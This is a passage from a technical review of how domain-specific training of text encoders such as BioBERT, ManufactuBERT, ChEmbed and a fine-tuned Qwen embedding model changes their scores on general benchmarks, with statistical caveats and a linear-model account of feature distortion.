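The 0.8-point loss on MNLI is therefore better established than the 4.7-point loss on RTE, because the MNLI loss is 2.5 standard errors from zero and the RTE loss is only 1.5. A true loss would need to be about 0.9 points on MNLI and 8.5 on RTE to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. BioBERT's gain on MRPC is also within sampling error, since that development set has 408 pairs and a standard error of about 1.5 points.

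These error estimates are rough because the ten models behind the formula were mostly much more accurate than BERT is on RTE. BioBERT also started from BERT's weights, so the two may agree more often than unrelated models do, which would make the true errors somewhat smaller.

McNemar's test accounts only for variation from the choice of test examples. Fine-tuning adds more variation because the head starts from random values and the training examples arrive in random order. Arumae and colleagues give one score per task and report neither the spread nor any repeated runs. Their RTE and WNLI scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, which is consistent with single runs and would be unusual for averages over several.

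The baseline is also uncertain, because Arumae and colleagues do not specify whether they used the cased version of BERT, which keeps capital letters, or the uncased version, which converts them to lowercase. BioBERT is cased, so if they used uncased BERT, some of the differences could come from capital letters and a different vocabulary instead of biomedical text.

### A second test on inference

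*Surf at MEDIQA 2019* (Nam, Yoon and Jung, 2019) also fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT on general inference, as part of preparing an entry for a clinical competition. On MNLI, BERT scored 83.52 and BioBERT 81.23. On SNLI, a large inference dataset built from image captions, BERT scored 90.39 and BioBERT 89.10. By the method above, both losses are more than four standard errors from zero.

BioBERT lost 2.3 points on MNLI in one laboratory and 0.8 in another. The size of the loss evidently depends on details of fine-tuning or on model versions. Neither team reports repeated runs, and a range of one to two points is about as precise as these results allow.

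On clinical pairs from MedNLI, BioBERT was ahead by 2.6 points on the development set and 1.6 on the test set. It gained about as much on clinical inference as it lost on general inference.

BioBERT kept that clinical advantage after training on about 900,000 general examples. Nam and colleagues also trained both encoders on SNLI, then MNLI, then MedNLI. BioBERT's test score rose from 79.04 to 82.63, while BERT's rose only from 77.49 to 77.98. The gap between them narrowed slightly on the development set, so the clinical advantage may not really have grown.

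### RoBERTa before and after biomedical training

Arumae and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with RoBERTa. They trained it for one pass over more than 4 billion tokens of biomedical articles, then fine-tuned the original and biomedical versions on five GLUE tasks (CoLA, SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and RTE). Average accuracy fell by 4.6 points, from 87.56 to 83.00. The loss across GLUE as a whole is probably smaller, because they chose the five tasks on which BioBERT had lost most, excluding WNLI.

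The losses were smaller on two other general tasks. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, F1 fell from 90.20 to 88.73. On CoNLL-03, where a model finds names in news stories, F1 fell from 90.11 to 87.35. In one news sentence about negotiations over Hebron, the original RoBERTa labelled the city as a person, and the biomedical version did not mark it as a name.

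The gains in biomedicine were smaller than these losses. The biomedical version improved by 1.7 points at recognising chemicals and diseases and by 1.9 at finding chemical–protein relations, and its score on BioASQ questions did not change. A second round of training, on 659 million tokens of clinical notes, raised the average on three clinical tasks to 84.8, from 82.0 for the original RoBERTa. It also took the average on the seven general tasks down again. That average was 88.3 for the original, 84.4 after the biomedical articles and 83.0 after the notes. (Arumae and colleagues also tried several ways to limit the loss, some of which kept most of the general score.)

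### ManufactuBERT and the case for broader text

Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, continued RoBERTa's training on text about manufacturing. They took the text from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages with about 15 trillion tokens. To select it, they trained a simple classifier on journal abstracts, patents and Wikipedia articles about manufacturing, and kept the 10 billion tokens that best matched. The resulting encoder improved on RoBERTa by 2.1 points across six entity-recognition tests in manufacturing and nearby fields, and by 0.8 points across three classification tests.

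They then fine-tuned it on GLUE without WNLI, alongside SciBERT and MatSciBERT, an encoder for materials science that continues SciBERT's training.

| Encoder | Starting point | MNLI | STS-B | RTE | CoLA | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Random weights | 87.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 | 63.6 | 86.35 |
| ManufactuBERT | RoBERTa | 85.35 | 89.17 | 68.11 | 50.89 | 81.84 |
| SciBERT | Random weights | 81.46 | 88.50 | 62.21 | 37.84 | 78.13 |
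| MatSciBERT | SciBERT | 81.03 | 85.83 | 62.58 | 34.27 | 77.00 |

ManufactuBERT lost about two points each on MNLI and STS-B, 10.6 on RTE and 12.7 on CoLA. Much like BioBERT, it lost a modest amount on similarity (STS-B) and on inference with plenty of training data (MNLI), and a large amount on grammar (CoLA). This pattern and the two scientific encoders' CoLA scores of 38 and 34 make BioBERT's CoLA score look less like an accident.

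Armingaud and Besançon credit their broad web corpus for ManufactuBERT's lead over the other specialised encoders. Manufacturing forums, product pages and patents vary more in style than research papers do, so an encoder trained on them should keep more of its general ability. On this account, SciBERT and MatSciBERT overfitted to academic prose. The explanation is reasonable, but the GLUE scores give it little support.

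Much of ManufactuBERT's lead probably comes from RoBERTa. SciBERT follows BERT's design and training recipe, so BERT is its natural baseline. *SciBERT* (2019) compares the model with the smaller BERT and reports an advantage of 2.11 F1 points on scientific tasks after fine-tuning. On the same eight GLUE tasks, BERT averaged 81.5 in tests by Arumae and colleagues. SciBERT's average was 8.2 points below RoBERTa's but only about 3.4 below BERT's, and it scored slightly higher than BERT on STS-B. ManufactuBERT's 81.84 is also close to BERT's average. Comparisons across laboratories are rough, but these suggest that ManufactuBERT began well ahead and lost a fair part of its lead.

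SciBERT also started from random weights and never trained on general text, so its low scores cannot show that it forgot anything. MatSciBERT is SciBERT with further training on materials-science papers, so comparing the two shows what that training changed. The average score fell by 1.1 points, including drops of 0.4 on MNLI and 2.7 on STS-B. The same testers evaluated both models with the same fine-tuning settings. The loss is small, although SciBERT may have had less general ability to lose.

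If training on broad text helps an encoder keep its general performance, ManufactuBERT should have lost less than encoders trained on research articles. It lost 4.5 points from RoBERTa across eight tasks, while BioBERT lost 3.6 from BERT on the same eight. Another encoder trained from RoBERTa is a better comparison, since a stronger encoder has more points to lose. When Arumae and colleagues trained RoBERTa on biomedical articles, accuracy dropped by 4.6 points across five tasks. ManufactuBERT dropped by 4.1 on four of those tasks, excluding CoLA, which the two papers score differently. Neither comparison shows much benefit from the broader corpus.

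ManufactuBERT's loss is uncertain because Armingaud and Besançon fine-tuned their own encoder on GLUE but copied RoBERTa's scores from the 2019 paper that introduced it. Some of the 4.5-point loss may therefore reflect different fine-tuning settings, particularly on small tasks such as RTE. Such settings can matter a great deal, as Tinn and colleagues found when they reset BioBERT's top layer before fine-tuning.

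Armingaud and Besançon trained a second version of ManufactuBERT after removing near-duplicates from the corpus, which cut the number of documents by about 80%. The average was almost identical at 81.78, but individual scores rose or fell by up to 1.5 points, which gives a rough idea of the remaining noise. Their explanation could be tested directly by training two copies of RoBERTa on equal amounts of manufacturing text, one broad and one narrow, then fine-tuning both copies and the original in the same way.

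### Software-engineering encoders in 2026

Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, continued training six general encoders on text from GitHub, Stack Overflow, the issue tracker Jira and paper abstracts, with all code blocks masked out. They then fine-tuned the original and further-trained versions of each encoder on 20 software-engineering tasks, such as deciding whether an issue reports a bug. They did the same on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE that includes two inference tasks but no sentence similarity. The table gives average scores for the original encoders and for versions trained on a further 3.3 billion tokens of specialised text.

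| Encoder | Software tasks: before | After | SuperGLUE: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 71.6 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 55.1 |
| BERT, larger | 62.6 | 69.6 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 71.1 | 72.9 | 64.8 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 57.4 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 63.3 |
| ModernBERT, smaller | 70.9 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| ModernBERT, larger | 72.4 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 62.3 |

On average, the six encoders gained 3.1 points on software tasks and lost 3.1 on SuperGLUE. Most of the gain came from the larger BERT and RoBERTa models, which started well below their smaller versions.

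Peña and Herbold used a Bayesian test to check whether each change was consistent across tasks. The test gives the probability that one encoder is better than the other, and they called a result decisive if that probability reached 0.95. Five of the six encoders scored lower on SuperGLUE, but the loss was decisive only for the smaller RoBERTa and the larger ModernBERT. With just seven tasks, the test can detect only large and consistent differences, so a result that was not decisive does not rule out a real loss.

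The loss sometimes shrank with more specialised training. The smaller BERT lost 4.1 points after 3.3 billion tokens, but only 1.6 after 11.7 billion. For the smaller RoBERTa, the losses were 4.6 and 1.2. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Peña and Herbold took the earlier scores partway through a longer run, when the learning rate was still high, and the encoders may have regained some general performance as it fell.

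The larger ModernBERT did the opposite, scoring 69.0 on SuperGLUE after 2.9 billion tokens, slightly above the original, and 62.3 after 3.3 billion. Peña and Herbold suggest that forgetting can happen quickly, but they used a single random seed and acknowledge that they cannot rule out chance. Chance seems more likely, because the learning rate was near its minimum by then and another 0.4 billion tokens should have changed the weights very little. In addition, around 20% of the models they fine-tuned on SuperGLUE produced ill-defined results, which often means that a model gave the same answer to almost everything. One or two such failures could shift a seven-task average by several points.

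Specialised text can also help an encoder whose earlier training was narrow. CodeBERT, originally trained largely on source code, gained 1.9 points on SuperGLUE after further training on 3.3 billion tokens of software-engineering prose, though this change was not decisive either.

### Encoders without general pretraining

An encoder trained only on specialised text should do badly on general tasks if that text lacks something they need. Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Domain Language Modeling* (2021) by training three encoders from random weights, one on 2.0 billion tokens of Wikipedia, one on 8.3 billion tokens of biomedical articles, and one on both. All three used the design of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The researchers then fine-tuned them on six GLUE tasks and on four biomedical tasks from the BLUE benchmark.

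| Training text | GLUE, six tasks | GLUE without WNLI | BLUE, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 70.9 | 73.8 | 69.7 |
| Biomedical articles | 70.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| Both | 69.1 | 74.1 | 71.9 |

The biomedical encoder scored only 0.3 points below the Wikipedia encoder on GLUE. It was worse at identifying paraphrases (65.0 against 70.8) but better at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (85.0 against 82.5). Nguyen and colleagues report that combining the two corpora hurt performance on GLUE, but the drop comes entirely from nine answers on WNLI. Without WNLI, the combined encoder ranks first, though its lead is too small to mean much.

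These results don't settle the question. The comparison leaves out MNLI, STS-B and CoLA, the tasks most relevant to BioBERT's losses. All three encoders scored between 50 and 53 on RTE, about what always guessing the same label would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues did not train any of the encoders to completion, and the differences between corpora might have grown with more training.

The biomedical encoder also did worse than the Wikipedia encoder on all four biomedical tasks, which is odd given how well PubMedBERT performs without training on any general text. The stopping rule may have contributed. Nguyen and colleagues stopped training each encoder when it reached the same accuracy at predicting masked words. If biomedical articles are more repetitive than Wikipedia, the biomedical encoder would have reached that accuracy sooner and learned less.

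The comparison also has only one encoder per corpus, and training from random weights adds random variation to the results. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. On a measure of gender bias in resolving pronouns, two copies differed by 0.2 on a correlation scale, more than the randomness of later training could explain. This is a reason for caution about a 0.3-point gap between two single encoders, although the bias measure is not a GLUE score.

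Peña and Herbold found much larger deficits when they trained new versions of their six encoders from random weights on 3.3 billion tokens of software-engineering text. The new versions averaged 11.3 points below the originals on SuperGLUE. *On the Universality of Deep Contextual Language Models*, an earlier survey by Bhatt, Goyal and colleagues (2021), found losses on general tasks in many cases, but neither training from scratch nor continued training was clearly better.

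The 11.3-point deficit is a poor measure of what specialised text lacks, however, because the larger BERT's training from scratch largely failed. That model scored 21.1 on the software-engineering tasks themselves, where the original scored 62.6. Peña and Herbold used the same low learning rate for new encoders as for existing ones, and a large network with random weights probably needed a higher rate or far more text. The smaller ModernBERT trained successfully from scratch, scoring 71.2 on the software tasks and 56.4 on SuperGLUE, against 70.9 and 57.2 for the original.

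## How much is lost when a specialised encoder is used on general text without retraining?

Most of the losses measured without retraining are larger than those measured after retraining, though the tasks differ. Two search models lost about 7 and 4.5 points out of 100 on general search after further training in a narrow field. On sentence similarity, BioBERT scores 3.7 points lower than BERT when neither has been trained on that task. However, narrow training can greatly improve general scores if the encoder has not yet learned to represent whole sentences.

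### How the contrastive loss moves embeddings

Most search models train with the contrastive loss described earlier for SimCSE, which researchers often call InfoNCE. It works like a multiple-choice test: given a query, which passage in the batch belongs to it? Suppose the right passage has a cosine of 0.70 with the query, two wrong passages have cosines of 0.60, and the temperature is 0.05. The probability of the right passage is then

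$$p = \frac{e^{0.70/0.05}}{e^{0.70/0.05} + 2e^{0.60/0.05}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-2}} \approx 0.79$$

and the loss is −ln 0.79, or about 0.24. Each wrong passage has a probability of about 0.11.

The training step changes the weights to raise the first cosine and lower the other two. The derivative of the loss is $-(1-p)/\tau$ with respect to the right passage's cosine, about −4.3 here, and $p_j/\tau$ with respect to each wrong passage's cosine, about 2.1. If one of the wrong passages had a cosine of 0.30 instead of 0.60, its derivative would be about 400 times smaller than the other's. Among the wrong passages, training therefore acts almost entirely on those already close to the query.

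When passage embeddings are crowded together, a larger batch makes the right passage harder to distinguish. Suppose the right passage in a batch of 16,384 has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the query and all the others have 0.57. At a temperature of 0.05, the right passage gets a probability of only 0.6%, because thousands of small terms add up in the softmax denominator. If the others had a similarity of 0.03, it would get 99.7%. Training on such batches therefore strongly favours spreading the passages out.

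The fine-tuning loss depends only on the texts in each batch. If every batch contains only chemistry texts, the embedding of an article about a football club has no effect on the loss. That embedding still changes, because fine-tuning updates the weights that produce it.

### ChEmbed, a search model for chemistry

*ChEmbed* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares an embedding model before and after this kind of training. The starting point was nomic-embed-text-v1, a general model with a BERT-like design and 137 million parameters. Its developers had already trained it contrastively on 235 million text pairs and then on 1.6 million examples with especially hard non-matches. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues trained it further on 1.7 million chemistry pairs, nearly all of which combine a real passage with a question that a large language model wrote about it. Their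 best version also has 900 chemical terms and word fragments in slots that BERT's vocabulary leaves unused.

For the main test, another language model wrote 5,000 questions about paragraphs from ChemRxiv, a site for chemistry preprints. The search model has to find the paragraph each question was based on from among 69,457 paragraphs. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) is the average of 1 divided by the right paragraph's rank, counted as zero if that paragraph ranks below tenth. The other tests come from MTEB and from ChemTEB, a chemistry benchmark modelled on MTEB.

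| Field | Task | Measure | Original | ChEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Search in preprints | MRR@10 | 0.781 | 0.882 |
| General | Search, ten tasks | NDCG@10 | 0.544 | 0.475 |
| General | Classification | Accuracy | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| General | Clustering | V-measure | 0.458 | 0.437 |
| General | Pair classification | Average precision | 0.851 | 0.849 |
| Chemistry | Classification | Accuracy | 0.838 | 0.817 |
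| Chemistry | Clustering | V-measure | 0.607 | 0.497 |
| Chemistry | Pair classification | Average precision | 0.591 | 0.545 |

V-measure compares automatic clusters with known categories, and pair classification uses similarity to decide whether two texts match.

The general search score fell by 0.069, or about 13%, while general classification improved slightly. The new vocabulary contributed little to the gain or the loss. A version with BERT's original vocabulary scored 0.879 on chemistry search and 0.467 on general search.

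The model also got worse at other chemistry tasks. Its clustering score fell by 11 points on chemistry texts but only 2 on general ones, so the losses do not simply grow as texts get further from chemistry. A model trained only to match questions with passages can lose some of its ability to group texts by topic, even in its own field.

Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of chemistry questions whose answers are in encyclopedia articles. The version with the original vocabulary averaged 0.672, against 0.728 for the general model. But the sets have only 27 and 18 questions, and statistical tests could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

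The gain on preprints is large, though some of it may come from learning how generated questions relate to their source paragraphs. The scoring is also strict, because it counts only one paragraph per question as correct, even when others are relevant. A chemist reviewed 50 test questions, including 25 where the right paragraph had missed the top ten. For 32 of the 50, the chemist found at least one other strongly relevant passage in the results.

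A separate test measured how well compounds could be retrieved by chemical role, using 518 roles such as inhibiting a particular enzyme. Average precision, which is higher when the right compounds appear early in the results, rose from 0.176 to 0.315. The compound descriptions came from a source that was also in the training data. When Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues removed the role's name from the descriptions, the scores dropped to 0.052 and 0.091, which means that much of the improvement depends on matching explicit wording.

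Encoders trained only to predict masked words did very badly at searching the preprints. BERT scored 0.099, SciBERT 0.100 and MatSciBERT 0.117. Training on scientific papers made almost no difference for models that had not also been trained to place related texts close together. Plain BERT's poor direct score on STS-B is a milder case of the same problem.

### Why general search suffers

ChEmbed got worse at general search even though it was trained for search. One likely reason is that its training compared chemistry passages only with other chemistry passages. The loss did not measure how well the model could tell two news stories or two financial documents apart, so training could weaken that ability without penalty.

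Measurements of the embeddings fit this account. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues took 800 preprint passages and 800 encyclopedia passages from the chemistry tests, and used the version with the original vocabulary to isolate the effect of training. Both groups spread out, the preprints more so: the mean cosine between passages fell from 0.570 to 0.030 for preprints and from 0.517 to 0.163 for encyclopedia articles.

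Search depends on the order of the results, so a lower average cosine is not damage in itself. The change in each passage's neighbours is more worrying. On average, only 35% of a preprint passage's ten nearest neighbours were still in its top ten after training, compared with 43% for an encyclopedia passage. Some of these changes may be improvements, but search scores are sensitive to them because the scores depend on small differences among the closest texts.

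Specialised encoders lose less on the other general tasks. For classification, MTEB trains a new classifier, which can give more weight to directions that specialised training has shrunk. Clustering and pair classification involve no new training, but they often need only coarse distinctions. InfoNCE treats two passages about the same reaction as non-matches if they belong to different questions and pushes them apart, which may explain the large drop in chemistry clustering.

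Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar kinds of query rather than unfamiliar subjects. ChEmbed was trained mostly on well-formed questions, while general search benchmarks also include factual claims, arguments and forum posts.

Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues describe their analysis of the embeddings as observational and say it does not show that changes in the embedding space caused the changes in search scores. The analysis also uses a single random sample of passages. A classifier could tell the two kinds of chemistry passage apart with 95.6% accuracy before any chemistry training, but the difference could come from genre, topic or formatting. The researchers recommend choosing a model by the type of text and the search task, because a label such as "chemistry" is too broad.

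Further training can also lower a strong model's score even when the field stays the same. In *When Fine-Tuning Fails*, Pande, Kumar and Damle (2025) started with a small embedding model already trained on a billion text pairs, including 9.1 million from the search collection MS MARCO. After they trained it on up to a million more MS MARCO examples, its MRR@10 on MS MARCO fell from 0.303 to 0.262 in their best run and 0.205 in their worst.

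Pande and colleagues suggest that the original model had little left to learn from this collection and that further training disrupted its embeddings. Their triplet loss may also be a cause. It compares each query with one right passage and one wrong one, and falls to zero once the right passage's cosine similarity to the query is 0.2 higher than the wrong one's. This is much weaker training than picking the right passage out of thousands. ChEmbed's recipe was better suited to search, as its chemistry score shows, but measuring how much of its drop in general performance comes from chemistry would require training the same starting model with the same recipe on 1.7 million general pairs.

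### A model for finding agent skills

A second example comes from a very different field, skill retrieval for AI agents. For each of the 4,997 queries in the SKILLRET benchmark, a model must find the right skill among 6,660 short descriptions. Chen and Wu (2026), in *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization*, tested a version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B fine-tuned for this task. The Qwen model derives from a text generator, so each token draws only on earlier tokens, unlike in BERT, but search systems use its embeddings in the same way.

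| Model | SKILLRET | General search, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 52.24 | 49.90 |
| Version fine-tuned for SKILLRET | 66.21 | 45.42 |

Fine-tuning raised nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, by 14 points in the specialist field and lowered it by 4.5 points outside it. Chen and Wu made this comparison to test TTT-EMBED, a method for recovering such losses without changing the model's weights.

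The general score covers 12,263 queries across tasks that include fact checking, finding duplicate questions, and searching scientific and financial text. Each task counts equally, so the 43 queries from MS MARCO have the same total weight as the 1,000 from Quora, a question-and-answer site. As with ChEmbed, the average probably hides a good deal of variation.

Some of the lost points may have come from the original model's earlier training on the same data. The 15 tasks include versions of two popular datasets, Natural Questions and FEVER. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) left both out of their tests because the models they studied, including this one, had reportedly trained on them. If so, fine-tuning could remove some of the original model's advantage on those tasks without harming search on unfamiliar general text as much.

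Neither this comparison nor the ChEmbed paper reports sentence-similarity scores, so the two losses apply to search and may not hold for similarity tasks.

### Fine-tuning with little effect on general scores

Myntti and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model to follow search instructions better and found very little change on MTEB. Many embedding models accept an instruction such as "retrieve the answer to the question", but often still return the text most similar to the query. For example, a search for "When did the bridge open?" may return "In what year was the bridge opened?" if the collection contains that question.

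One study added a paraphrase of every question to a collection of answer passages from SQuAD. The original model ranked the right passage first for 1.4% of questions with the paraphrases present and 72.4% without them. After fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, some of which used paraphrases as non-matches, the model ranked the right passage first for 47.0% of questions with the paraphrases present and 70.6% without them. A second model, trained on translations between English and eight other languages, improved from 10.2% to 56.9% when paraphrases of the English sentences were present.

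Across all 41 tasks of the revised English MTEB, the average score for each type of task differed only slightly between the two models. The ability targeted in training improved greatly, so a large change in one behaviour does not have to come with a large general loss.

Several features of the training probably helped. In half the SQuAD examples, the model had to find paraphrases instead of answers, which gave it continued practice at judging similarity. Myntti and colleagues added these examples to avoid catastrophic forgetting. They also used a learning rate of one millionth, far lower than in many other fine-tuning experiments. Their text was not very specialised either, since SQuAD passages come from Wikipedia and the translation pairs are short sentences on many subjects. A model trained this way should be less likely to lose general abilities than one trained only on chemistry texts.

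### Learning to represent sentences

Contrastive training on a narrow corpus can even improve general scores. In *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) started with MPNet, a BERT-sized encoder not yet trained to embed whole texts. They trained it on 24,347 abstracts submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treating two random two-sentence excerpts from each abstract as a matching pair. They used the InfoNCE loss with a temperature of 0.05 and a batch size of 64.

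After one training pass over the abstracts, MPNet's average on 19 MTEB tasks rose from 38.9 to 51.8. The gain was 21.4 points on sentence similarity, 20.0 on search, about 10 each on clustering and reranking, and 2.7 on classification. Its STS-B score rose from 52.0 to 71.7. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 100 batches, which took about a minute on one graphics processor. The same procedure added 6.8 points to BERT's average and 10.7 to RoBERTa's.

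Some general tasks benefited, but MPNet's accuracy dropped from 66.5 to 62.5 on Amazon review sentiment and from 52.8 to 49.7 on tweet sentiment. The model was trained on pairs of excerpts from the same conference abstract. These share a topic but contain few strong opinions, so the training does little to preserve information about sentiment.

To explain the large average gain, González-Márquez and colleagues distinguish two effects. In sentence adaptation, an encoder trained only on individual words learns to produce a useful vector for a whole text. In domain adaptation, it learns the distinctions that matter in a particular field. They separate the two by training MPNet on Reddit posts and testing it on ICLR abstracts. The test predicts each abstract's topic from its ten nearest neighbours.

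Training on Reddit improved accuracy on ICLR abstracts by 14.7 points, and training on the abstracts themselves added another 5.3. The Reddit gain is nearly three quarters of the total improvement, and most of it must come from sentence adaptation, because Reddit posts have little in common with machine-learning papers. This split applies to one encoder and one target corpus, and would probably be different elsewhere.

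This distinction helps reconcile the results. MPNet had a lot to gain from sentence adaptation, and those gains carried over to general text. The models behind ChEmbed and the SKILLRET version had already learned to represent whole texts from far larger and more varied data. Further narrow training could mainly add domain distinctions, without a large general gain to offset any harm to general search. MPNet scored 51.8 after training on ICLR abstracts, well below the 58.8 the same base model reached after training on more than a billion varied pairs.

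González-Márquez and colleagues also trained an encoder of the same size from random weights. When they trained and tested it on the same collection, its accuracy averaged only 2.6 points below that of the pretrained encoder. But after training on ICLR abstracts, it did much worse on general text, with an MTEB average, excluding classification tasks, 18.9 points below the pretrained encoder's.

### Sentence similarity after general training

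One comparison for BioBERT falls halfway between evaluation with retraining and evaluation without it. In 2020, Gabriele Sarti released versions of BioBERT and SciBERT trained on general inference pairs from SNLI and MNLI to produce sentence embeddings. The BioBERT version's model card lists both models' Spearman correlations on STS-B next to that of a BERT model with the same kind of training.

| Encoder | STS-B |
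|---|---|
| BERT | 77.12 |
| SciBERT | 74.50 |
| BioBERT | 73.40 |

None of the three trained on STS-B. BioBERT is 3.7 points behind BERT here, compared with only 0.7 points in the earlier GLUE tests, where both encoders had trained on thousands of STS-B pairs. This is consistent with training on the task restoring most of the lost performance. However, the two results come from different laboratories, and the model card gives only one score per encoder.

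With 1,379 pairs in the STS-B test set, each correlation has a standard error of a little over one point. The gap between BioBERT and BERT is therefore probably real, while the one between BioBERT and SciBERT could easily be due to chance. These standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

BERT's lead over BioBERT is harder to attribute to forgetting because SciBERT, which had no general pretraining, did at least as well as BioBERT. Either BioBERT lost most of the advantage from its general pretraining, or that advantage was small to begin with and BERT did better for some other reason, such as details of training.

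### Inference classifiers in other fields

If specialised training damages inference in the same way, a classifier trained on medical or scientific sentence pairs should do worse on general ones. Most of the evidence is indirect. In *MSCINLI*, Sadat and Caragea (2024) built an inference dataset from papers in five areas of computing, including hardware, security and machine learning. They assigned the training labels automatically from linking words. For example, they labelled a sentence beginning with "therefore" as following by reasoning from the one before. They then deleted the linking word so that a model would have to work out the relation from the remaining text.

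Separate RoBERTa classifiers were fine-tuned on 25,464 pairs from each of six subject areas, including computational linguistics, and each was tested on all six. The average F1 was 74.7 when the training and test areas matched and 73.2 when they did not. The largest drop was 2.9 points, and the classifier trained on networking papers scored slightly higher on hardware than the hardware classifier did. Scores from repeated runs often varied by a point or more, so individual differences are uncertain.

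Moving to everyday language would be a bigger change than moving between the six areas, which all use similar academic prose. The labels also differ from MNLI's. Sadat and Caragea use entailment, reasoning, contrast and neutral, and two sentences can contrast without contradicting each other. A low score on MNLI could reflect this mismatch as much as any loss of language ability.

Inference datasets can also be compared by how well they prepare models for a different task. In *Transferability of Natural Language Inference to Biomedical Question Answering* (2020), models trained on an inference dataset before learning to answer yes/no questions from BioASQ. Models trained first on general pairs from MNLI reached 88.6% accuracy on one year's questions and 89.5% on the next, while those trained first on clinical pairs from MedNLI reached 77.8% and 78.7%.

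The general pairs in MNLI were better preparation than the medical pairs in MedNLI, even for biomedical questions. MNLI is also about 30 times as large, which could account for the whole difference. Sadat and Caragea found the reverse on one task with a larger specialised dataset. Training RoBERTa first on about 230,000 scientific pairs raised its F1 at classifying citations from 69.6 to 73.0, while training it first on MNLI lowered the score to 59.7. On two other tasks, neither dataset changed the score by more than a point. The amount of data and its similarity to the final task both seem to matter.

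### An early measurement in reading comprehension

Fine-tuning on a specialised domain was known to reduce general performance before specialised embedding models became common. In *Forget Me Not*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT to find answers in SQuAD's passages, reaching an F1 of 87.6. They then fine-tuned copies of this model on seven other question sets and tested each on SQuAD again. Six of the sets were web searches about medicine, computing, film, finance, law and music, and the seventh came from BioASQ. The average F1 on SQuAD fell to 72.4, a loss of about 15 points. An older model, QANet, lost about 20 points.

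This evaluation is direct because the model kept its output layer and was not trained further on SQuAD. The loss is much larger than the 1.5-point drop that Arumae and colleagues found after training RoBERTa on biomedical articles and then retraining it on SQuAD. But the two experiments differ in more than retraining. Xu and colleagues trained on new labelled answers, which can change how the model answers questions as well as its reading comprehension.

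SQuAD's answers are usually only a few words long. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and it penalises answers that are too long.

| Second training set | Average answer length (words) | F1 on SQuAD afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 18.9 | 68.4 |
| Law | 18.5 | 71.9 |
| Finance | 14.0 | 72.6 |
| Medicine | 13.7 | 72.6 |
| Music | 6.6 | 72.6 |
| Film | 6.5 | 73.8 |
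| BioASQ | 2.4 | 75.0 |

Models tended to score lower on SQuAD when their second training set had longer answers. The subject of the training set seems to matter less. BioASQ is the most technical of the seven sets and has the shortest answers, and the model trained on it kept the most of its SQuAD score. Seven sets are too few to be sure, and even the BioASQ model lost more than 12 points. But some of the apparent forgetting probably occurs because the new training data taught the models to give longer answers.

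## How can fine-tuning distort features that other text needs?

Fine-tuning can change an encoder's features for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data while leaving its features for other inputs mostly unchanged, so that one head no longer suits both. This is called feature distortion. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves that it happens in a simple linear model, and image classifiers behave largely as the proof predicts. The evidence from text is weaker. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model keeps RoBERTa's features much closer to the originals, but it improves accuracy on unfamiliar text by less than a percentage point on average.

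### A linear model of fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues replace the encoder with a matrix $B$, which turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features. The head is a vector $v$ of $k$ weights, and the prediction is

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The correct answers have the same form, $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, for some ideal encoder $B_\star$ and ideal head $v_\star$. Pretraining has produced an encoder $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. The head is new, so it starts at zero or at random values.

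If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their answers, the squared error is $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$. Its gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The final $X$ in the gradient causes the problem. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so the gradient is also zero along $u$ and gradient descent never changes the features $Bu$. It does change the features of directions that appear in the training data. Kumar and colleagues consider a case with roughly 10,000 input numbers, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 dimensions. Half of the input space would then keep its original features.

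The head has no such division. It learns from the training inputs alone, but every input passes through it.

### A worked example

Suppose each input has two numbers and the true answer is their sum, $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained encoder computes one feature with weights (0.707, 0.707). This feature is perfect, since a head that multiplies it by 1.414 gives the right answer for every input. The head's multiplier starts at 0, and the only training input is (1, 0), with answer 1.

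Write the encoder as $(b_1, b_2)$ and the remaining error as $r = 1 - vb_1$. With very small training steps, the weights change at these rates:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2rb_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2rv, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

It follows that $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ both grow at the rate $4rvb_1$, while $b_2$ stays at 0.707. The difference between $v^2$ and the squared length of the encoder therefore keeps its starting value throughout:

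$$v^2 - (b_1^2 + b_2^2) = 0 - (0.5 + 0.5) = -1$$

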